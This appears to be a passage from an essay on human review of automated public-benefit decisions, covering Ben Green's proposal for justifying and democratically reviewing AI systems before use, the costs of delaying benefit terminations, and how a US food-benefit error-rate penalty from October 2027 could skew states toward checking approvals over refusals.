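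*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an alternative from the researcher Ben Green. Before using an AI system, an institution would have to justify and evaluate it, then submit it to democratic review. This puts responsibility on the people who can change the system or refuse to buy it. It should supplement checks on individual files, because a well-justified system will still make some mistakes. An agency that relies on reviewers should publish the measured share of errors they catch and give them the time and authority to reject the system's output.

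Review can also do harm by delaying a decision, but the delay doesn't harm a claimant whose benefit continues in the meantime. At $1,000 a month, holding all 500 terminations for a week costs the agency about $100,000 in payments to the 400 people who really are ineligible, plus $5,000 for the reviews. This prevents about $180,000 of lasting harm, even without the extra weight.

Delays hurt new applicants. Chohlas-Wood warns that reviewing food benefits before payment could slow approvals and burden applicants with requests for documents. A mistaken approval is a pooled error, one overpayment among thousands, so the agency can pay approved applicants at once and check a sample later. A person should review each refusal quickly, because a wrongful refusal is a concentrated error.

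US states will soon have a financial reason to review approvals for food benefits more closely than refusals. From October 2027, a state whose payment errors reach 6% of its food benefits will have to pay part of the cost of those benefits, which could be hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The error rate is calculated from a sample of households that receive benefits, so it includes overpayments and underpayments but not eligible people whom the state turned away. A state could lower its rate by delaying approvals for extra checks, without reviewing any refusals.
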